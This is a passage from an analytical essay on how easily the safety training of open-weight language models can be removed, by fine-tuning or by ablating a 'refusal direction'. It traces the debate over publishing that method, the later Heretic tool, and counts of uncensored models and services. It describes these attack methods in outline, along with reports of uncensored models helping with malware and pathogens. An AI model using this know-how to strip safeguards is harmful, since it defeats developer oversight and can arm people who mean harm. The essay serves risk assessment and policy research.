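Ordinary training methods make this shortcut likely. People who write example answers don't write ones that start helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful text that would be penalized, so it is rarely trained to stop partway through a harmful answer. Someone who fine-tunes the model then only has to change the first few words of its answers. In the 2024 experiments, the share of harmful answers from the Llama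 2 chat model rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two fine-tuning steps and to 87.9 percent after six.

Guo and colleagues found that after harmless fine-tuning, the internal signal for refusing in Llama 3.1 still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew faster and overtook it. When they replaced the final layer's activity with that of the model before fine-tuning, they recovered 96.9 percent of the lost preference for refusing. Ten examples of refusals were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero. This suggests that the model had not forgotten which requests were harmful, which fits the separation between recognising harm and refusing that *Minionese* describes.

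Guo and colleagues also measured how strongly small changes in the weights affect a model's refusals. In part of the final layer, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after harmless fine-tuning, compared with only 1.2-fold for science questions. This may be why refusals weaken before general ability does. They studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and leave open whether much larger ones behave the same way.

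*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) offers a weaker argument for shallowness. When the researchers switched off the components that a model relied on most for reasoning, the model could still identify unsafe requests. They conclude that refusals rest on superficial cues. But the paper also notes that the safety task was much easier than the reasoning task, and a model may need fewer working components for an easy task however it learned to do it.

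Dataset size may also explain part of this. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a 2025 theoretical result that further training weakens what a model learned from a small dataset more than what it learned from a large one. Safety training uses far less data than pre-training, so further training tends to move a model back towards its pre-training behaviour.

This weakness persists even though developers have known about it for some time. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful examples were still enough to make Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, answer more than 70 percent of harmful requests. A Qwen2.5 model answered 72 to 79 percent, and a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters retained its refusals no better.

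### Does it matter if refusal has several directions?

Refusals that depend on more than one direction would be harder to remove if the model had several independent mechanisms, any of which could trigger a refusal, because an attacker would have to disable them all.

Most of the evidence suggests instead that any one of several directions can control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models for regions of internal activity in which every direction controls refusal, and found such regions with up to five dimensions in all the models tested. An attacker needs only one direction from such a region, so the extra dimensions give the attacker more options without making the attack harder.

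Joad and colleagues have the best evidence that some refusals have a backup. They pooled harmful requests that three models had refused and removed one direction at a time. Removing the main safety direction turned only 12.5 percent of the refusals into answers in a Qwen model, 14.1 percent in Llama 3 and 1.8 percent in Gemma 2. These low rates are hard to reconcile with their other finding, that safety refusals collapse when that direction is removed, though the mix of requests in the pool may explain some of the difference. Even if there are many directions, removing a single direction based on all 11 kinds of refusal turned 87.1, 69.5 and 81.1 percent of the refusals into answers in the same three models.

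The newer findings therefore weaken the simple explanation of why safety training is fragile much more than they weaken the claim that it is fragile. Refusal has more than one mechanism, but fine-tuning never relied on there being only one. If anything, the more complicated explanation is worse for defenders, because a developer who protected one direction, or one small group of weights, would leave other routes open. Very large models could be an exception. Joad and colleagues, who studied models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, suggest that models above 70 billion may have more redundant internal mechanisms.

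### When a base model is a good enough substitute

The argument from public base models is strongest for simple questions, because questions followed by their answers are very common in text.

In 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues, the base version of the smallest Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of 330 test requests, and the base version of Google's Gemma-7B to 85.4 percent. Their chat versions did so for 0 and 2.1 percent. In a 2023 study, the same Llama 2 chat model gave harmful answers to 80.0 percent of the same requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. The two studies may differ in small ways, and a harmful answer is not necessarily a competent one. Even so, someone with a single plain question for a model of that size would have gained fairly little by removing the chat model's refusals instead of using the base model.

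Joad and colleagues cite 2024 work which found that base models already refuse a substantial number of requests, and that refusal directions taken from chat models also work in them. Pre-training text contains many examples of people declining requests, so a model could easily learn to refuse from it. Safety training may then mostly strengthen an existing tendency, which would help explain why it changes the model so little.

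A base model becomes a worse substitute for a chat model as the task gets longer. Yang and colleagues chose to attack chat models partly because base models are not good enough at dialogue and following instructions, which makes chat models easier to misuse. Someone who wants a page of propaganda can write the first lines and let a base model continue, but debugging malicious code over an afternoon requires a model that can keep track of earlier requests, respond to corrections and carry out the next step when told to.

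Yang and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which 1,000 examples were enough to teach a base model to follow instructions. But anyone able to do that could also fine-tune the safety training out of the chat model, with a tenth of the examples or fewer, and keep everything else the developer had taught it. So for longer tasks, starting from the base model is hardly a separate way to get an assistant without safety training. The base model also becomes a worse substitute for the chat model as more of the chat model's usefulness comes from later training.

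### Who could remove refusals by April 2024

The premise is sound for people who already knew how to fine-tune a language model. They could remove the refusals of any major open chat model that researchers had tried, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, for a few hundred dollars at most. Lermen and colleagues had withheld their modified weights, training data and exact method to make copying harder, but this can't have held back a capable engineer for long, because Qi and colleagues had put the code for their 2023 experiments online and Yang and colleagues had described theirs in detail. Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, was too new for any of these studies, but nothing in them suggested that it would hold up better.

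The four papers establish very little about whether people who had never trained a model could remove safety training. Researchers ran every experiment, and nobody tested how far a beginner could get with the same task. The $200 cost shows that money was not the obstacle, but it does not show how many people could have removed the training with that budget.

Zhan and colleagues produced the training answers for GPT-4 with a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 that somebody else had uncensored, and they treated it as publicly available when they worked out the cost of repeating their experiment. So by November 2023, anyone who could run or rent a model of that size could have had one of the best open models with its refusals removed, without training anything themselves. This supports the no-new-risk argument much more strongly than the price of fine-tuning does, but it covers only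 one model.

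## Whether an easier method brings in new people

By April 2024, people who knew how to fine-tune could remove a model's refusals. The refusal-direction method could add to the risk by letting people who could not fine-tune, or would not have bothered, do the same. The number of such people depends on how much harder fine-tuning was.

### What each method requires

For a model with 70 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues reported a computing cost of under $5, compared with under $200 in the fine-tuning study by Lermen and colleagues. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the $200 also covered generating the training examples and the teams worked on different models. Both sums are small enough that the difference would not stop someone planning a serious fraud, though it might put off a student, or a hobbyist who wants to modify a dozen models.

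The paper also compares the two methods more directly, on a model with 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning it took about ten minutes on one A100, a data-centre chip, which would cost about 33 cents at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Fine-tuning was also slightly better at removing refusals. So for a small model, neither cost nor results gave much reason to prefer the new method.

Fine-tuning took work because of the data. Arditi and colleagues used 243 examples, each pairing a request with an answer, and found the set laborious to build. Their own method needed no harmful answers. This is a real advantage, but an attacker can fine-tune with fewer examples, since Qi and colleagues had managed with 100 or fewer. One person can also build a dataset and share it, so the work falls mostly on someone who is starting alone and doesn't know what a good dataset looks like.

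Memory can be a bigger obstacle than price. Fine-tuning takes considerably more memory than running a model, even with memory-saving techniques such as LoRA, because the computer must hold many intermediate results while it works out how the weights should change. A home computer that can just about run a model may therefore be unable to fine-tune it. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, named this in 2024 as one of the main situations in which the new method would be the better choice. Anyone willing to pay for a larger machine and set it up can rent one, so the problem mostly affects hobbyists using their own equipment.

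| What a person needs | Fine-tuning | Removing the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Money, 70-billion-parameter model | Under $200, including the examples | Under $5 of computing |
| Memory | Considerably more than running the model | Little more than running the model |
| Harmful example answers | Usually, from ten to a few hundred | None |
| Skill | Preparing data and managing a training run | Adapting published code |

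The last row is the hardest to measure. The comments under the April 2024 preview show a few of the people who were trying the method in its first weeks. One person wanted to repeat the Llama 3 results, found that some supporting software did not yet handle that model, and asked for help. Another had written and shared a variation on the code but believed that the software could not save an edited model. After a reply explained how to do it, this person wrote, "I just want to learn." Both could program, but neither sounds like an expert. They resemble the moderately skilled people whom Shevlane and Dafoe thought a publication would help most. However, two readers of a research forum are a tiny and unusual sample.

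### The argument under the preview

The preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, and drew more than 80 comments. Much of the argument was about the value of interpretability. Critics asked whether studying a model's internals had produced anything better than ordinary methods.

One sceptic doubted that the new technique would beat fine-tuning in a fair comparison. The sceptic thought that someone who only wanted to remove refusals, and who set up the fine-tuning carefully, would probably end up using it. Another commenter replied that fine-tuning "can be a pain and expensive" and asked for evidence that fine-tuning was better. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the project more meaningful than finding an arbitrary pattern inside a model, because the team had picked a problem of practical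 importance. But Shah agreed that it was not yet close to doing something useful that well-tuned existing methods could not.

In this discussion, Nanda described a cheaper way to remove safeguards as "a real result (albeit the opposite of useful)", but wanted more benchmarking before claiming with much confidence that this method was cheaper. The preview's ethics section had stated the lower cost without that caveat. Nanda also did not think the method could do anything qualitatively new, but would count even "a novel technique that's a bit worse than fine tuning" as a partial victory.

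Making the method better at removing refusals strengthened the team's case that interpretability could do something practical, but weakened their case that publishing the method added no risk. Nanda's view at the time was at least consistent. If the method was slightly worse than something people could already do, there was little reason to expect many people to want it.

Other commenters pointed to how people were receiving the edited version of Llama 3. One argued that if better tools already existed, it should have drawn little interest, but people were calling it effective. Someone replied that this was "a very reasonable criticism."

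Nanda also gave the example of Simon Lermen, first author of the $200 fine-tuning study, who had used the new method on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to help create data for red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it). Nanda noted that Lermen clearly knew how to fine-tune and had chosen not to. This is good evidence that the method was convenient, but it hardly shows that the method brought in new people, because Lermen could already remove refusals and had help from Andy Arditi, first author of the paper on the new method.

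A dispute over who found the method first bears on how long it would have stayed unknown if the team had kept it private. Andy Zou, whose 2023 work on representation engineering had also studied and altered models' internal activity, complained that a demonstration released with that work already bypassed refusals in a similar way. The team answered that the demonstration covered one prompt on one model, and that their own informal attempts with that approach had not worked consistently without making the model incoherent. Another commenter had published an early variant but said it damaged coherence too much to be useful.

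Several groups were this close, so another team would probably have published a dependable version before long. That reduces the effect of this publication, although a delay might still have mattered for models released in the meantime. The team's answer to Zou also shows that they had added reliability. An expert can often get an unreliable technique to work, but a less skilled person needs one that works the first time on whichever model they have.

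### Nanda's reassessment

Nanda later returned to the question in a review of the preview, apparently written for LessWrong's annual review, in which users reassess older posts. A member of the site's team announced the round for posts from 2024 in *Are we full of bullshit?*, explaining that it was meant to check whether posts that had excited people still made sense. Users spend about a month writing reviews before the final vote. The site's *lesswrong review* page dates the results of that round to 7 February 2026, so Nanda probably wrote the review earlier that winter, more than a year and a half after the preview.

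Most of the review is about the paper's scientific influence. Nanda calls it probably one of the most influential papers he has supervised, with more than 400 citations, and writes that it inspired at least some research within all the frontier labs. For a while, people often named it when he asked what had drawn them to interpretability. The project's original goal was to trace the whole mechanism behind refusal, and the single direction was a fallback. Nanda did not expect the paper to be a big deal, because he already took it as standard wisdom that models represent most concepts as single directions.

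He then asks whether publishing it was good overall. The team had discussed this somewhat in 2024, and Nanda had thought publication "clearly fine" for two reasons. Fine-tuning was well known to remove refusals cheaply, so anyone who really wanted to remove them would do that. And once one person has done so to an open model, they can supply the modified model to everyone else. The paper's ethics statements depend on this premise but omit it.

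Nanda writes that he "was wrong on that one" because "there was real demand!" He guesses that people took up the method because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and because others wrote good software libraries and tutorials for it. He thinks this mattered most to open-source users with few resources.

Despite this admission, Nanda still believes that jailbroken open models "would have been available either way" and that the paper made no big difference to this. He had hoped it would make people more aware of how fragile the safeguards on open models are. He thinks it probably did, but does not know whether anything changed as a result. Overall, he guesses that these effects were all fairly small and that the paper's influence on research outweighs them, so the review does not support reading the admission as regret about publishing.

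Nanda retracts his prediction about behaviour but can consistently keep his conclusion about risk, because the two depend on different quantities in the earlier illustrative calculation. He was wrong about how many people would remove refusals themselves, but his remaining defence depends on how many models would have had uncensored copies anyway. That defence may be right, but the review gives no figures for it, and the people who took up the method also supply the copies.

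### Newcomers and people who switched

There is clearly demand, since Hugging Face hosts thousands of models with "abliterated" in their names. Later in the same discussion, a team member admitted not knowing why people preferred the technique to fine-tuning, but took its popularity as proof that it was better by some measure.

We can't tell from a method's popularity how many of its users were new to removing refusals. Some, like Lermen, switched from a method they already knew. One person can also upload dozens of models, and the people who download them need no skill in either method, so many downloads may reflect the work of very few people.

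Upload records on hosting sites could help separate newcomers from people who switched from fine-tuning. A researcher could check whether each account that has shared an abliterated model had earlier shared a fine-tuned one. Accounts that had probably belong to people who switched. The number of remaining accounts would be a rough upper estimate of the newcomers among uploaders, because some experienced people never shared their earlier work or have opened new accounts. The researcher could also check whether uploads of models uncensored by fine-tuning fell as uploads of abliterated models rose. If they fell by about as much as the others rose, the new method mostly replaced the old one. The records would not include people who edit models but never share them.

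Nanda believes that uncensored models would have been available anyway, and the uncensored Llama 2 that Zhan and colleagues were using in 2023 somewhat supports this. But that is one well-known model, and the belief has to hold for the models people would want to misuse, at the time they want them.

A better test would compare release dates. For each important open model, a researcher could record when the developer released it and when the first working fine-tuned and abliterated uncensored copies appeared. If the fine-tuned copy usually came within days of the release, Nanda is right and the paper changed little. If the abliterated copy often came months before the fine-tuned one, the paper gave people access sooner.

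After April 2024, even this comparison becomes hard to interpret. A skilled person who sees an abliterated copy has less reason to make another by fine-tuning, so the lack of a fine-tuned copy does not show that nobody would have made one otherwise. Models released in 2023 are a better guide, because fine-tuning was then the main way to uncensor them. Counting how many of them had a good uncensored copy, and how soon, would give a fair idea of what would have happened without the paper, at least in the first year after it came out.

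### Why demand is not the same as misuse

Many people want a model without refusals for reasons unrelated to crime, so even a perfect count of newcomers would not show how many of them mean harm. Chatbots refuse innocent requests, and some users object to refusals on principle. One commenter on the preview was disappointed that safety researchers took refusals seriously as a safety measure, and called them "corporate censorship policies." Nanda replied that a lot of such censorship was dumb. He said refusals still mattered because future models might help terrorists make better biological weapons, though he did not think the models of 2024 could.

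Researchers are another source of demand, and the easiest to trace. About twenty later posts link to the preview, on subjects such as detecting deception, defending models against harmful fine-tuning and testing whether refusals still work when a model acts as an agent. *Test your interpretability techniques by de-censoring Chinese models*, a post from January 2026, proposes removing refusals as a way to test interpretability techniques.

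This visible record overrepresents researchers, who publish their work, and hobbyists, who upload models and compare them in public. Criminals have good reason to keep quiet, so their absence among the known users is weak evidence that no criminals use the method.

A survey would have trouble finding the newcomers who intend serious harm, even if everybody answered honestly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an easier method brings in 10,000 people and ten of them intend serious harm. A random survey of 500 of the 10,000 would have about a 60 percent chance of including none of the ten. It could then find only hobbyists and researchers, even though the ten might account for nearly all the harm.

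Other kinds of evidence would be more informative:

- **Criminal cases.** Investigators who seize a computer can see which models are on it. A file would often show whether its maker had used fine-tuning or abliteration, and chat histories might show what the model contributed. But police catch only some offenders, and court documents may not mention such details.
- **Records from hosting companies.** Some people run uncensored models on rented services instead of their own machines. A company that offers such a service could estimate, without identifying anyone, what share of requests concern fraud, malware or sexual images of real people. Careful criminals would avoid it, so the estimate would probably be too low.
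- **Criminal forums and markets.** Buyers and sellers there discuss which tools work. If they recommend abliterated models by name, or sell services built on them, that would be direct evidence of demand among people who mean harm. Sellers also exaggerate, so a researcher would have to test what they sell.

Finding an abliterated model on a fraudster's laptop proves that a criminal used one, but it proves added risk only if the fraudster could not have done the same thing with a fine-tuned copy, a jailbroken closed model or no AI at all. To count as a new harmful user, a person must intend harm, have a task that needs a model without refusals, have no suitable copy already available, and have enough skill to edit a model but not to fine-tune one. Someone who only downloads a copy could also count, but only if nobody would have made a suitable one by fine-tuning.

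This narrow description favours Nanda's view that the effect was small, but it does not imply that the effect was zero. Whether each condition holds depends on the model and the date. The condition about available copies is most likely to hold just after a strong new model is released, before anyone has uncensored it.

### Coding agents and the skill gap

The skill needed for either method may have fallen since 2024. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and debug programs on a user's instructions, can do the kind of work that troubled the two commenters on the preview. If an agent can solve these problems, the user no longer has to know why a piece of software does not support a model or how to save the result.

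In principle, agents should help more with fine-tuning, because it has more steps that can go wrong. They could also reduce the work of preparing examples. If agents make both methods about equally easy for a beginner, the refusal-direction method will still need less memory than fine-tuning, but not much less skill. Publishing another such method would then bring in fewer new people than it did in 2024, even though more people could remove refusals overall.

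Agents could also make it less useful for researchers to withhold their code. If an agent can build a working program from a paper's description, publishing the finding differs much less from publishing the code. Developers can train closed agents to refuse such work and can monitor for attempts, but someone running an uncensored open-weight agent faces neither obstacle.

An experiment could measure how far this has gone. Researchers could train a small model to refuse a harmless request, ask beginners to remove that refusal using one method or the other, and give half of each group a coding agent. The success rates would show how much easier the 2024 method is for beginners and how much of that advantage remains when an agent does the programming.

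## From paper to push-button tools and ready-made models

In April 2024, anyone who wanted to use the refusal direction had to adapt researchers' code to their model. By the end of 2025, one program automated the whole process, and by the autumn of 2026 a paying customer could use a finished model through a web browser. Different people took each step, and few seem to have been connected to the team that discovered the direction.

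### How the work became a single command

Arditi and colleagues released demonstration code with their findings, and readers of the preview were adapting it within weeks. Other people then wrote the libraries and tutorials that Nanda later credited with some of the demand. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of uncensored models and cybercrime, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found 548 abliterated models on Hugging Face in data running to March 2025. The makers of 180 of these models said which script they had used, and they named only six scripts in total. So about a third of the models, and probably more, came from a few shared programs.

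According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models on Hugging Face and software on the code-sharing site GitHub, removing refusals required a working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025. Late that year, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a program that automates the removal with a single command. The law firm Akerman describes a test in which a Financial Times journalist used Heretic to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The modified model answered requests about biological agents and malware that the original had refused. One journalist's result doesn't show how well beginners in general would do, but it is some evidence about people who aren't researchers, which the fine-tuning studies of 2023 didn't provide because researchers did all the work themselves.

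Uploads of uncensored models rose abruptly in late 2025. 10a Labs counted no models made with Heretic in October and 132 in November, which was 55.5 percent of that month's new originals (altered, uncensored models, not counting copies of them). People had uploaded about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months, and they uploaded about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

Heretic does not explain the whole increase. If its share stayed near 55 percent, other methods were producing roughly 150 models a month, well above the old average. A 22-month average can hide growth that was already under way. A fifth of the originals also carry no sign of the technique used, so some of those may be Heretic models too.

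The survey also provides the closest thing to a count of newcomers. The number of accounts that had published an original rose from about 640 to more than 1,055 after Heretic appeared. At the earlier pace of about 29 new accounts a month, some 130 would have joined anyway, which leaves around 285 that Heretic may have brought in. Its users were also more likely to continue, with 48.7 percent stopping after one model, compared with 69 to 75 percent of people who used fine-tuning. An easier method probably did bring in new people, at least among those who share their work, but the jump followed the tool, 19 months after the preview.

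### Why the counts disagree

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic in July 2026. NPR had reported over 6,000 abliterated models at the end of May, up from about 600 in 2024. Nanda's review, from the winter before, cites more than 2,000. These figures do not all count the same labels, so they should not be combined into a growth curve.

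An earlier, peer-reviewed count was larger. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), published in *Future Internet*, found 8,608 repositories (pages that hold a model's files) in September 2025. The search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock" as well as "uncensored", so they would also have caught models that were not abliterated.

| Source | Data up to | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
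| Lin and colleagues | March 2025 | Models without safeguards, including ordinary base models and compressed copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching a broad list of terms | 8,608 |
| Nanda | Winter 2025–26 | Abliterated models | Over 2,000 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Compressed copies of originals | 8,164 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
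| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | Over 6,500 |

Lin and colleagues reached the largest single figure with a different approach, mapping which models and datasets each model derived from and inferring from its relatives whether it had safeguards. This can identify an uncensored model even when its maker never says it is uncensored, but it also includes models such as the original Mistral 7B, which had no safeguards to remove. Nearly three-quarters of their models are compressed versions of others.

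For the question of publication, the 3,471 originals are probably the most useful number, because somebody decided to remove a model's refusals in each case. Even that count is approximate, because 10a Labs sorted its search results with an AI classifier, threw out about 30 percent as irrelevant, and did not check the sorting against human judgement.

A model's label doesn't guarantee that its refusals are gone. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models, which complied with 80.0 percent of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2 percent for unmodified ones. In a sample of 84 models, Lin and colleagues got answers to 69.3 percent of harmful requests. The abliterated models answered 68.0 percent and the fine-tuned ones 77.6 percent. With only about a dozen models per method, this is weak evidence of a difference, but it doesn't support the idea that people chose abliteration because it removes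 refusals more thoroughly.

Downloads are even harder to interpret. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million for the whole collection, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single popular Qwen model with its safety training intact. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user, and someone who rents a new machine for each run will download the model again each time. Lin and colleagues' figures imply a total closer to 180 million, but ten models account for almost half of that, and most of the ten are general-purpose releases such as Mistral 7B.

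### Copies, and what people build with them

Most people who want an uncensored model cannot run the file its maker uploads, because it is too big for a home computer. Someone else usually compresses it first. 10a Labs found that each original is compressed 2.4 times on average, and that most people who compress models don't alter them. Three accounts produced 52 percent of the compressed copies. The busiest has about 3,000 discussion threads and takes public requests from users who want a particular model in a convenient format.

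The strongest evidence that one person can supply many others is that other people made about 1,800 compressed copies of a single maker's 192 original models. Downloads are similarly concentrated, with five of the 1,303 accounts in Sokhansanj's data serving 60.6 percent of them.

10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub, including chatbots, security tools and document processors, that use or recommend an uncensored model. About 30 new programs appeared a month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. That growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, before Heretic existed, and coincided with the spread of a service that lets users easily install compressed models. Developers seem to have responded more to convenient packaging than to the number of models on offer.

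Studies disagree about what these programs are for. 10a Labs classified 411 of them, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read 229 such programs and put only 14 in that category, all of them for sexual role-play or stories. The 10a Labs survey covers more recent software and used a wider definition that includes hacking and fraud, but it relied on an AI classifier, so 25 percent may well be too high.

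Lin and colleagues also examined 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty advertised services, and in the other 12 experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for the criminal chatbots on sale. The one guide they describe in detail recommended four models, none with "abliterated" in its name. More recently, NPR reported that the security company Alice had found a cybercrime forum where one user wanted help making scam calls with AI and another recommended Heretic. This is direct evidence of interest among people who mean harm, but it doesn't show that anyone followed the recommendation or that a fine-tuned model would have worked less well.

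### Uncensored models as a business

Companies sold access to uncensored models before abliteration became common. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web services that ran on them. One erotic role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and charged $19.99 a month or more. But general-purpose access was still rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI services.

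Hobbyists and businesses now supply each other with uncensored models. Venice.ai, which also sells access to mainstream models, commissioned its own uncensored model from a well-known maker, and community accounts have since repackaged that model 73 times. The company also offers a model that somebody made with Heretic, and it charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its uncensored products.

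A company called Abliteration has named itself after the technique. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes it as a Palo Alto startup founded in 2025. At the end of August 2026, it released a modified version of GLM-5.3, a capable Chinese open-weight model that had come out that month. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that customers can use it through a browser or connect their own software to it. In the same article, a co-founder argues that defenders need such a model to imitate attackers. The company's page *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API* has listed plans at $10 and $25 a month. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, reports that the company added a cheaper model in October, based on one from DeepSeek.

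Such a service reaches people who lack the powerful computer needed to run a free download. Its operator can also see what people ask the model, which is normally not possible once weights are released openly. Abliteration has largely given up that oversight by promising not to keep customers' requests or the answers. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, but Wright cites a TechCrunch test in which the service agreed to write code for stealing saved passwords and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen. The company could presumably refuse these requests too, so allowing them is a business decision and not a consequence of the technique.

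### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. An abliterated model can do some of these things without having been designed to, and Stokel-Walker points out that the policy doesn't clearly distinguish between the two cases. In early October 2026 the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The same account kept another abliterated version of GLM-5.3, which users can download after accepting conditions. Its maker says this version refuses only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model openly intended for cyberattacks and left others.

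Uploaders can get around a rule against advertising by choosing a less conspicuous name. The rule may still help by making a model harder for casual users to find, but the same capability stays online. Hugging Face also relies on users to report violations, according to Lin and colleagues, who found that 16.5 percent of the models they studied carried the site's warning that they were not suitable for all audiences.

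Removing a model does not remove its copies. Lin and colleagues found a third of their models on at least one of five other platforms. By the time 10a Labs published its survey, Hugging Face no longer hosted the account behind 936 of the compressed copies, but 10a Labs says that copies of those models persist elsewhere. It thinks that action against the few large repackagers, which it calls the narrowest point in the supply, would affect availability more than action against individual makers. That is plausible for obscure models, but someone else would soon repackage a popular one.

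Weidmann disagrees that anything needs removing. Abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine," he told Stokel-Walker, and he calls the training it removes censorship. He told NPR that AI is a tool, and that criminals use tools. He worries more that a few companies decide what is acceptable, and that unrestricted models available only to the powerful would "lock in power structures forever." He is working to keep Heretic available even if sites such as Hugging Face take down abliterated models.

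Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he thinks offering the finished models to everyone is different and makes the collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys." He wants a conversation with Hugging Face about what it hosts. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the dispute, adds that Woodward considers unrestricted models effective for investigating vulnerabilities. It also reports Weidmann's claim that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, disagrees with both because she thinks the benefits do not make up for the risks of a model that nobody can recall.

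Arditi told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." According to 何, Arditi wants researchers to look for a middle way between models that their developers control completely and models with almost every restriction removed, so that users could adapt a model without removing all of its safeguards. That would suit the security analyst whose model refuses to examine malware, but not Weidmann, who objects to somebody else setting the limits. The means of removing the remaining safeguards are also already public.

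### How much of this the paper caused

The number of uncensored models was growing before anyone had published the refusal direction. Lin and colleagues counted 42 new ones in April 2023, a year before the preview, and 872 in March 2025. By the end of that period, the total included 1,620 models trained on uncensored data, about three times the 548 made by abliteration, although training on uncensored data had a head start. By May 2026, abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumbered those uncensored in other ways, according to research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium, cited by NPR.

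The supply therefore changed fairly slowly after the discovery, then fast once the method was automated. This partly supports the researchers' case. Heretic's models appeared 19 months after the preview, which would probably have been long enough for another team to publish a reliable version, so the surge might have come at about the same time without this paper. But a tool like Heretic needs a mature method to automate, and the libraries and tutorials that matured this one grew out of the paper, so a later discovery might have delayed the tool.

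An easier method can still matter when one uploader can serve everyone, because somebody has to get round to each model first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people are able to uncensor a popular new model, and each has a 5 percent chance of doing so in any month. The first copy will take about a month to appear on average. If an easier method raises the number of people to 200, it will take about three days. For an obscure model that each person has only a 0.1 percent chance of uncensoring in any month, the average wait falls from about four years to five months. Without the easier method, the popular model would still have lost its refusals about 27 days later, but the obscure one might have kept them for as long as anybody cared about it.

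Both effects are visible in practice. One account used Heretic on models from 72 families in 79 days, a range that would be hard to cover if someone had to prepare a training run for each. Abliteration was also fast, selling its version of GLM-5.3 within a month of the model's release. The DeepSeek model it adapted next has "1017" in its name, which looks like a date. If it is, the uncensored version was on sale six days after that date.

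How much those days matter depends on the model. In the 10a Labs data, 41 percent of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Hobbyists could already fine-tune models of that size cheaply, so much of the surge probably adds little to what a criminal could get before. But few people have the extra memory needed to fine-tune the largest models, so if publication added risk, it was most likely in the first weeks after each of those few releases. Nobody has yet compared how fast fine-tuned and abliterated copies of the largest models appeared.

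### Dividing the responsibility

Someone who commits a crime with an abliterated model bears the primary responsibility for it. Others may also be responsible, because two people can each be fully to blame for the same harm if either could have prevented it.

The researchers contributed the idea. They could foresee that people would build on it, since papers often lead to tools, but they had no say in what others built, and the idea has research uses unrelated to removing safeguards. Releasing the code was a separate decision and is harder to excuse, because a slower, more restricted release would still have let other scientists check the main finding. Even so, withholding the code would probably have gained little time. If it was one of the six scripts that Lin and colleagues found, the other five would have remained. Some of those may have been based on the team's code, so the delay could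 have been longer, but it seems unlikely to have lasted until late 2025.

Weidmann's contribution has the clearest measured effect. He also set out to let anyone remove refusal, whereas Arditi and colleagues were trying to understand it. He could reply, as the researchers did, that somebody else would have done it, which is quite likely given how coding agents improved through 2025. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection applies to him and to the researchers, because an excuse that relies on the next person being willing would cover everyone in the chain. Weidmann rests his case instead on his view that unrestricted access is good in itself, and anyone who shares that view will see the same upload figures as evidence of success.

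The researchers can no longer act, but Hugging Face can, even though it did not invent or build anything in this chain. It could apply its policy to what a model does as well as to what its page advertises, or look for violations without waiting for reports. The people who compress models and the companies that sell access to them also make a new choice with every release. So do the developers who publish weights knowing how easily the safety training can be removed.

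*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), a CTC Sentinel article by the director of Tech Against Terrorism, proposes requiring developers to test how well a model resists abliteration before releasing it openly. It would also extend duties to companies that run models for other people. Those duties could cover a paid service, whose operator can detect misuse by monitoring for it, but they would not affect someone who has already downloaded the model.

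## How capable a model remains, and what that capability can now do

The risk from an uncensored copy depends on how much of the original model's ability remains after the edit, and on how much harm a person can do with that ability. Someone who wants help with malware gains little from a model that agrees to every request but can no longer program. This was a real possibility in 2024, since one reader of the April preview had published an early variant of the method that damaged the model's coherence too much to be useful.

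### The 2024 tests

Arditi and colleagues ran standard tests on their models before and after the edit. MMLU covers general knowledge, ARC covers reasoning about school science, and GSM8K covers arithmetic word problems. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The table gives the change in percentage points for the largest model in each family.

| Model | Knowledge (MMLU) | Reasoning (ARC) | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | TruthfulQA |
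|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
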